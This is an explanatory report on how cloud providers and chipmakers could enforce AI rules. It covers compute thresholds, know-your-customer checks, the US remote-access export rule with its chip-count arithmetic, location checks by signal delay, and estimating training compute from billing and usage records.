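# How compute-provider verification can enforce safety rules on AI training and deployment

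## What it means to check and refuse AI computing work

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips in data centres, often using thousands at a time. Many rent the chips from a cloud company or use a parent company's supply. The supplier can see some of what a developer does with the chips and can cut off access. Compute-provider verification ("compute" means computing power) uses these abilities to enforce rules on AI. The supplier, or somebody working with it, establishes what a computation is and refuses it if it breaks a rule.

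The proposed methods range from reading billing records to building checks into the chips. Providers already do some of this, such as keeping records of who uses their hardware and how much, but much of the rest is still only proposed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, warns that many of the technologies it describes "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

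### The parties

- The customer is the person or organisation whose work runs on the hardware, usually an AI developer.
- The compute provider supplies the hardware. Most often this is a cloud company.
- The chipmaker designs the chips. What a chip can record, prove or refuse depends largely on choices the chipmaker made before selling it.
- The verifier checks evidence about a workload, meaning one computing job, against a rule. The provider can do this itself, and so can a public body or an outside organisation.
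- The government usually writes the rule and receives reports about breaches. Rules can also come from an international agreement or from a provider's own terms of service.

One company can hold several of these positions. Google designs AI chips and owns data centres. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Google uses some of its computing power for its own Gemini models and some for outside cloud customers. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration makes checking more practical because only a few suppliers have to cooperate, but some of them would be checking themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, also treat a company that supplies only itself as a compute provider, so that a developer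 cannot escape a rule by labelling its work internal.

It therefore matters who can test the evidence. In an independent check, someone other than the provider and the customer can test the evidence. In a private check, the provider relies on evidence or criteria that outsiders cannot test.

### Training, inference and compute thresholds

To train a model, the developer's software runs through a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, write code or do some other task. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months and then ends, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model. Developers also use compute for research, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts separately. Rules about which models a company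 may build mainly concern training, and rules about which it may offer to the public mainly concern inference.

The usual unit for the total computing work in a training run is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures how fast a machine can do that work.

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations and about 28 hours to reach 10^25. Real training runs take longer because chips never sustain their theoretical maximum throughout.

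Figures like these are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Under the July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer has extra duties, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

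The American order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). California's SB 53, enacted that September, uses the same 10^26 threshold and also counts later fine-tuning and other material changes towards the total (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

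Lawmakers chose compute because the dangerous abilities they care about are hard to measure and impossible to test before a model exists. A developer can work out the size of a training run in advance, and Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because it tracks performance on standard tests. Compute also suits enforcement better than data or algorithms, which are far easier to copy and share. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that large collections of chips are hard to acquire or use unnoticed, that a supplier can withhold them from a particular user, and that anyone with access can count them.

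A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated, however. In March 2024, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield counted three or four systems above the EU threshold. Epoch AI later listed 33, in a survey running to about mid-2025, and found another 22 that it could not confidently place above or below it. Where developers published too little, Epoch estimated training compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise to settle whether the rule applies to a model near the threshold. The European Commission can amend the threshold.

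The thresholds also depend on what developers choose to disclose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that every jurisdiction it compared relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, and the review must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them. Inference is a separate gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but do not govern what happens to a model afterwards.

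### From a rule to a refusal

Every method of checking follows the same basic steps. Someone turns the rule into a property that a verifier can check, someone produces evidence, the verifier compares the evidence with the property, and someone accepts or refuses the work.

The rule "no wide deployment before a specified safety test" resembles one that Baker and colleagues use as an illustration. No machine can check it as it stands. "Deployment" needs a definition. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other programs, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. "Wide" needs a numerical threshold, perhaps a number of users or chips. The rule must also specify the test, its version, the pass mark, and how much a developer may change a tested model before it counts as a new one. The checkable property might then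 be that every inference workload above a certain size runs weights that a recognised tester has already passed.

The evidence must link the tested model to the model the public will use. Three cryptographic tools help with this.

- A cryptographic hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single number in the file changes the string, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash, so a hash of the weights works as their fingerprint.
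- A commitment is a value that fixes the content of a file without revealing it, often a hash of the file combined with a random number. A developer can hand over a commitment today and reveal the file later, and the recipient can then confirm that it is the same file.
- A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a message with a secret key and that others can check with a matching public key. It shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this message. The message may still be false.

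In the example, the tester signs a statement containing the hash of the weights, the name of the test, the result and the date. When the developer wants to launch, the verifier obtains a hash of the weights that the provider's machines are about to run. If the two hashes match, the signature is valid, the result is a pass and the date is early enough, the provider starts the workload.

A compute provider refuses work that does not pass its check. Refusal can mean declining to start a workload, stopping one that is running, or declining to accept its result, as computers in a blockchain network do with an invalid block. The rule should also cover developers who supply no evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors may presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, and suggest that AI rules could work the same way.

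The hash of the running model is the difficult part in practice, because developers guard their weights and ordinary cloud companies do not inspect their customers' work. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider would need direct access to a customer's code and data to establish whether the customer had run a particular evaluation. One possible remedy is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it loaded.

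In a simpler version of the sequence, the provider checks paperwork. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold compute for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes the same arrangement at the international level and calls it technically feasible. This check would confirm that the developer sent a notice, but not that the notice describes the training run accurately.

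Even a perfect proof of what ran does not show that the rule is adequate. If the hashes match, the signatures are valid and the test came first, the verifier knows that this model passed this test before its launch. But the test may measure the wrong thing, or the danger may begin before launch, when the developer's own staff start using the model. For this reason, Baker and colleagues, who study how to verify compliance with technical rules, say that a separate analysis is needed to determine whether those rules address the original concern.

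Thresholds have the same weakness. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at that task after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield. That is below even the American order's special threshold for biological models. Even an exact count of its training compute would not have revealed its abilities.

### Four roles for a compute provider

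Heim and colleagues divide what a provider can contribute into four roles. Applied to the safety-test rule, with their 2024 judgement of what was technically feasible, the roles look like this:

| Role | General task | Under the safety-test rule | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models, data and facilities | Prevent the theft of untested weights | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, not against persistent experts |
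| Record keeper | Keep information on customers and their usage | Preserve evidence of who ran large inference workloads, and when | High, since providers already keep such records |
| Verifier | Check identities and the main features of workloads | Look for a valid test record before launch | Likely for identity, type and size of large workloads, but not for the code and data inside |
| Enforcer | Limit or deny access | Decline to host the model until the record exists | High for a whole account, but not yet for one particular model |

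Record keeping is passive because the provider mostly stores data it would collect anyway for billing and maintenance. Verification takes active work, such as estimating the size of a training run and comparing it with what the customer reported. Neither role requires the provider to pass everything on. It might release its records only when an authority produces a warrant, and report unprompted only when a customer starts a very large run.

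Heim and colleagues also separate verification from enforcement. A provider might refuse a customer because of police intelligence, without checking any workload itself. It might also find a violation and impose a milder penalty than a ban, such as a fine or a smaller allocation of chips. Other industries have precedents for both verification and enforcement. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks check their customers and act against illicit payments.

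The last row of the table is important for the example. To stop one untested model, a provider that can block an account but cannot single out a model may have to stop everything the developer runs, including models that passed.

### Declared and undeclared use

A provider that performs all four roles well still sees only the work on its own machines. To judge whether a whole system of checks is complete, Baker and colleagues start from declarations. Organisations report to the verifier what large computing clusters they own and what they use them for, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The verifier then has four things to establish:

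- Declared work was as claimed. In the example, the developer is really serving the model that it named.
- Declared work has the required properties. A developer might openly declare a launch that lacks a test, in the hope that nobody notices.
- Known data centres do no large undeclared work. Their chips must not also be serving some other, untested model.
- No large hidden data centres exist, nor any large scattered collections of chips, that could run the model out of sight.

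If all four hold, all large-scale use complies with the rule. If one fails, strong verification of the others does little to compensate, because a developer intent on breaking the rule will do so where detection is least likely. For example, using invented figures, if a verifier would catch 95% of violations in each of the first three categories and 30% in the last, its chance of catching a determined violator is about 30%. Small violations in several categories can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each category's limit below the overall limit.

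Compute providers can help most with the first three, since they control the machines and hold the usage records, but they can do little about data centres that belong to someone else. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to data cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Its survey of data centres, which covered only large and visible sites, located facilities holding 15% of the total. Some of the chips without a traced owner belong to smaller companies or are in China, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the monitoring of known sites to remain workable even if dangerous models come to need much less compute. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first.

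## Identity and location checks required of cloud providers

At the data centres a verifier knows about, the easiest fact to establish is who is renting the chips. Banks already use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before or while they serve it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require the same checks from companies that rent out large amounts of compute. Their two main reasons were that this would give the government early warning of worrying advances in AI and close a loophole in the export controls that keep advanced chips from certain countries.

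Egan and Heim considered rented compute easier to control than chips that are sold, because a cloud provider decides how much compute a customer gets and can suspend access at any time, while a seller loses control of a chip once the buyer has it. Under their proposal, the government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers and revise it as AI changed. It would also tell providers which records to keep and which customers to report, build up its own staff to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

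The US law now in force serves the export-control purpose. A plan that would also have given early warning lapsed in 2025.

### How a know-your-customer check works

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a provider in Malaysia for 1,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips. A full check has six steps.

1. Identity. The provider obtains the company's registration documents, address and payment details, and the name of the person authorised to sign. It compares them with the public company register, since a customer can write anything on a form.
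2. Ownership. The provider traces who owns and controls the company, up to the ultimate parent. In this example the Singapore company turns out to belong to a holding company whose own parent has its headquarters in Shanghai.
3. Screening. The provider compares the customer and its owners with government lists, such as the US Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. It also asks whether the order makes sense. A small furniture importer that wants 1,000 AI chips needs to explain why.
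4. Continued monitoring. Owners change, governments add names to their lists, and a customer that began with 50 chips may later ask for 1,000. The provider repeats the earlier steps when something changes.
5. Reporting. If the customer meets the criteria in the rule, the provider informs the authority or applies for a licence.
6. Refusal. Without the licence, the provider declines the order, limits it to an amount the rule allows, or ends a service it has already started.

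In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) used their own judgement to rate this kind of check alongside others that the US could introduce within about a year. They focused mainly on companies that export chips, but added that cloud providers could make similar checks on their customers.

| Method | What it establishes | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
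| Enhanced KYC check | Who the customer is and who owns it | Established | Medium |
| Audit of KYC checks | Whether the company really made the checks | Relatively established | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Whether the stated purpose is plausible | Relatively established | Low |
| Audit of cloud capacity | How much compute the provider gave each customer | New | Medium |
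| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | Established | High |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | New | High |

The "enhanced" check uses specialised software to search corporate filings for links to restricted organisations. Avellar and Grunewald consider it effective for finding concealed owners before a sale, but say it cannot serve as continuous monitoring. A cloud provider is better placed than a chip seller to monitor customers, because it still controls the machines after the contract begins and can see when a customer's use grows.

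An audit would make the provider's own check closer to an independent one. A government-accredited auditor would review whether the provider had followed the government's guidance, but no such accreditation system exists yet. Even a perfect audit would confirm only that the provider had checked properly, and both the provider and the auditor could still miss a well-hidden owner.

### The gap in the earlier law

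Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and requiring foreign resellers of their services to verify customers' identities. Commerce published draft rules in January 2024 that included customer identification programmes. It had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

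Export controls applied to chips but not to their use over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022 and amended the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). But according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer even if shipping them to that customer would have been illegal.

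Chinese institutions openly used cloud services to access chips that US rules barred from export to China, which was legal. Reuters found in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to two such chips, Nvidia's A100 and H100. The university bought the service through a Chinese intermediary and described the purchase in a public tender document. An identity check alone would not have stopped the purchase, because no rule required Amazon to refuse the university.

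The controls already took ownership into account for chip purchases. In its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if the company is located elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023. So the Singapore company in the example would have needed a licence to buy its 1,000 chips but not to rent them.

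### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, while the agency was still collecting comments and could still amend it. In a press release, BIS (2026) said that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

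The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. As BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, and it includes China. BIS will decide each application case by case. (Its text calls the chips "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips, the term that a recent executive order substitutes for AI.)

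In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a warning sign in a transaction, which BIS calls a red flag, creates a duty to inquire, and a company may not "self-blind" by keeping relevant information away from itself. The provider in Malaysia therefore could not defend itself by saying it never asked who owned the Singapore company. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership.

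The duty continues after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that a later change of use can also require a licence, even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. For example, an operator that bought chips to serve German manufacturers needs a licence if it starts serving a large Chinese company, even though the chips have not moved.

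Data centres that served such customers before publication must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

One licence exemption covers chips used for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network, because BIS does not consider these systems the same threat to national security. To rely on this exemption, a provider has to know something about the workload as well as the customer.

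The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. For the provider in Malaysia, checks therefore begin when it orders the chips, long before any customer asks to rent them.

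### How many chips the threshold allows

The volume of computing power becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with. The export regulations define it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can often process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

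Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 gives a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure relies on a shortcut, called sparsity, that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The export formula leaves the shortcut out, which halves the speed to about 989.5 trillion. Nvidia's figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the remaining step is to multiply by 16:

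989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is therefore about 758 H200s. This is consistent with an earlier rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which places the H200 below 21,000 TPP. For Nvidia's newer B200, which reaches about 36,000 TPP, the threshold is about 333 chips. The number will keep falling as chips get faster unless BIS raises the threshold.

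The Singapore company's 1,000 H200s amount to 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold. Splitting the chips evenly between two data centres might not bring the company below it. Each site would have only 7.9 million TPP, but Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Operators with several sites may therefore have to work out which of them count as linked.

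TPP is a rate, whereas the training thresholds in the EU and California count total operations. At their theoretical maximum on 16-bit numbers, 758 H200s would perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, they would need about 154 days to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to reach California's 10^26. A customer just below the export threshold could still train a substantial model given enough time.

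Shenzhen University's purchase would probably fall far below the threshold. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, $28,000 pays for an eight-chip server for about seven weeks. Eight H200s have around 1% of the computing power that would trigger the licence requirement.

### Conditions on chips sold to China, and the bill in Congress

A provider inside China can also have to check its customers. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China and Macau, and began deciding case by case. BIS attached several conditions about remote access:

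- The organisation receiving the chips must have rigorous KYC procedures to keep out prohibited users, such as military ones. The exporter must obtain a description of these procedures and submit it.
- The exporter must list the intended cloud customers that are located or have their headquarters in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent does.
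- If the recipient rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that neither it nor its cloud customers will give prohibited users remote access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them. They must also not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

The same rule requires an independent laboratory in the US to test a sample of each shipment. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer, and it must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The rule doesn't require a similar independent test of the KYC procedures. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but a Chinese data centre's customer records are much harder to inspect than chips in an American laboratory.

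The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control foreign access to restricted technology over a network, so the department would no longer have to rely on controlling chip exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Avellar and Grunewald still discuss regulating cloud access as a future possibility in their study, which first appeared in August, so the bill had not become law by then.

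The November rule applies to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centres. It less clearly covers a Chinese company that rents chips located inside the US, so the bill would still matter. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* also concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position on cloud services without entirely reversing it.

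None of these rules depends on whether a model is safe. BIS justifies the November rule by what advanced models could do, including helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, but providers check headquarters, ownership, location and quantity. A company with American owners can rent 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model without triggering § 744.24, while a Chinese company needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips for a harmless model, unless that model is a recommender system. A provider enforcing a rule such as "no wide deployment before a safety test" can use KYC to identify which developer to ask for the test result, but not to find out whether the model passed.

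### Finding a chip by signal delay

The controls also depend on where chips are, and BIS has limited means of finding out. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with their records, but visits are expensive and people can deceive the inspectors. US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro used dummy servers to hide that they had already shipped the real ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works.

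Researchers have concentrated on locating chips by the time a message takes to travel, because satellite positioning signals do not reliably reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge to show which chip is replying and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay.

A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think-tank, turns this into a simple formula:

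D = 200 × T

T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, and D is the greatest distance in kilometres that the chip can be from the landmark.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending the challenge. The one-way time is 5 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. It could be in Singapore, much of Malaysia or part of Indonesia.

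A slow reply gives much less information than a fast one. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and congestion adds delay. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York goes through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travels 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. The formula would only show that the sender was within 11,050 kilometres. A slow reply may therefore mean that somebody has moved the chip or that its connection is poor, and the verifier has to investigate which.

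The verifier can calculate more cautiously by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. No signal can travel faster, so nobody can cheat by using a quicker connection. In the Singapore example, the limit becomes 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes Hong Kong. But with a wider limit, more chips whose location was reported truthfully get no clear result. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS expected this to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

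Several landmarks locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must be within all of their circles. With good coverage, the best recent methods have achieved a median error of less than 10 kilometres. Enforcing export controls usually requires knowing only which country the chip is in. One nearby landmark is enough to tell some pairs of countries apart, but this is harder for chips close to a border.

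Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but note that it reveals little about uninstalled chips in transit or in a warehouse. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen conclude that combining delay checks with physical inspections would be the most robust and practical approach, producing leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive. But they also find "significant shortcomings" that limit the value of such a system and that they think earlier discussions had not taken seriously enough.

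### Who sees the results

CSET recommends that a chip location system make one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and for reporting any that are elsewhere. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Chips can change hands several times, and if each owner has to report on its own chips, the owners with the most to hide are the least likely to report. The landmark servers should belong to a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest.

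On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software had been optional until then, and *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for a rival location system, still described it as "opt-in" in November.

When Nvidia first presented the software in December 2025, operators installed a program on their servers that sent information about the chips to a portal hosted by Nvidia. Operators could use the portal to see the condition, use and location of their chips. Under that design, the check is private, because regulators and outside researchers see the results only if the operator or Nvidia shares them.

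The requirement nevertheless gives Nvidia information that a chip seller would not normally have after a sale. If a neocloud in Malaysia reports 5,000 chips and later reports only 3,000, Nvidia can ask what happened to the rest and refuse to supply more. But *5G CATS* notes that Nvidia's system and the delay-based schemes only report whether a chip is inside the permitted region, and leave enforcement to an exporter, a regulator or an inspector.

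### Objections on cost and scope

The Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, would legally require location verification. Its critics argue that this would be too expensive and reveal too little. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. The article adds that location would not show whether a chip in Singapore was serving an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

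Supporters of the delay method reply that it needs much less than continuous tracking. The 2024 study by IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a similar figure for the software update and says that Nvidia's chips can already gather the data. CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost", though the system it recommends also includes physical inspections. The low estimate is plausible for the software, but it leaves out much of the work of investigating suspicious results.

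The objection about context is stronger, because a location check cannot identify a remote user, however cheap or accurate it becomes. The November rule addresses this by requiring the data centre to identify its customers. But KYC cannot detect chips that smugglers have moved to an unknown data centre. Regulators therefore need both checks, and will still miss a restricted user who hides behind a convincing owner at a known site.

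Nvidia has also resisted endorsing the Chip Security Act, and has said that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop the chip working outside a permitted area. This answers the claim that the bill would force Nvidia to build a kill switch, but it does not prohibit one.

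Cloud companies' trade groups raised a different objection to the plan under Executive Order 14110. They told the Commerce Department that identity checks would be costly and would drive foreign customers to providers outside the US. The November rule partly avoids this loss of customers because it applies to the chips, wherever the provider has its headquarters. A Malaysian company with Nvidia chips faces the same licence requirement as an American company operating in Malaysia. A provider that uses Chinese chips does not face this requirement, so customers who object to the checks can still switch to one if those chips are good enough for their work.

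The November rule has opened new disputes about scope. Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for a broad set of industries and calls some of BIS's statements about existing data centres "contestable". It identifies the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key issues for comment. BIS's introduction to the rule leaves unclear whether a provider with several unrelated Chinese customers, each below the threshold, must add their compute together. It refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies". BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of the existing ones, since the same customers already needed a licence to obtain the chips.

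The threshold means providers do not have to apply for a licence for every small Chinese customer, but they still have to investigate those customers. A company that rents 400 H200s is well below the limit on its own, but not if another customer with 400 has the same parent company in Shanghai. The provider has to examine the ownership of both customers to find this out.

Much of this work falls to companies because BIS cannot do it alone. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not fully close the gap between its duties and its resources. They consider an imperfect check worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. They also say that investigators need to follow up on what verification finds, and that confirmed violations need to lead to enforcement action.

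## What a cloud provider can learn from usage records

An identity check establishes who is renting the chips, but not what the customer does with them. For that, a provider can turn to records it already keeps for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. Heim and colleagues compiled this list from the privacy policies of large and small providers and from conversations with some of them:

| Record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
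|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
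| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most reliable usage records, because a customer cannot use 10,000 chips unless the provider allocates and charges for them. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

Even without the code and data in the last row, a provider can use these records to estimate a large workload's size and type.

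### Estimating the size of a workload

The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × P × U × T

C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, U the utilisation and T the time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is always below 100%, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

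Suppose a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H200s. Each has a peak speed of about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the figure used above for the export threshold. At 40% utilisation, the calculation is:

10,000 × (9.895 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^18) ≈ 25.3 million seconds ≈ 292 days

The provider knows the number of chips, their type and the rental period from its bills. It has to measure or assume the utilisation, and the answer depends heavily on it:

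| Utilisation | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Total after 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 390 days | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 292 days | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 234 days | 1.28 × 10^26 |
| 100% (theoretical limit) | 117 days | 2.6 × 10^26 |

If a provider knows only that utilisation during a 300-day rental was between 30% and 50%, it cannot tell whether the customer crossed California's threshold. It also cannot tell from a bill whether the customer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. H200s can work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would cut the 292 days to 146.

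The theoretical limit is still useful for ruling customers out. Even with 8-bit numbers and perfect utilisation, 10,000 H200s need about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. A provider can therefore clear anyone who rented that many for a month from the bill alone.

Heim and colleagues call the estimate from billing data "theoretical" and one from measurements "empirical". Each chip's counters record how many instructions it executes, and other instruments record how much data moves through its memory. Power consumption also helps with the empirical estimate, although it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

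The European Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute from either their chip use or the model's design, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The second method uses the number of parameters, which are mainly the model's weights, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters, all active for every token, would need about 10^26 operations to train on 16.7 trillion tokens.

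A provider normally doesn't know these numbers, but the customer can declare them. If the declaration implies 10^26 operations and the chips could have performed three times as many, the provider can ask what the rest were for. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed runs or smaller experiments.

Even an exact total gives only an upper limit on the computing used for any one workload. The same 10,000 chips could have trained one large model or ten small ones, or spent the year running a public chatbot. A provider's total can also be too low, because a customer may use several providers and each sees only its own share. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, and all report in a standard form.

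### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use hardware differently. In training, the software runs a batch of data through the model and then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. The chips then exchange their results, update the weights and start on the next batch. In a large run this cycle takes about a second, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), and the data centre's power draw rises and falls with it. Inference needs only the forward pass, and its workload depends on how many people are using the model.

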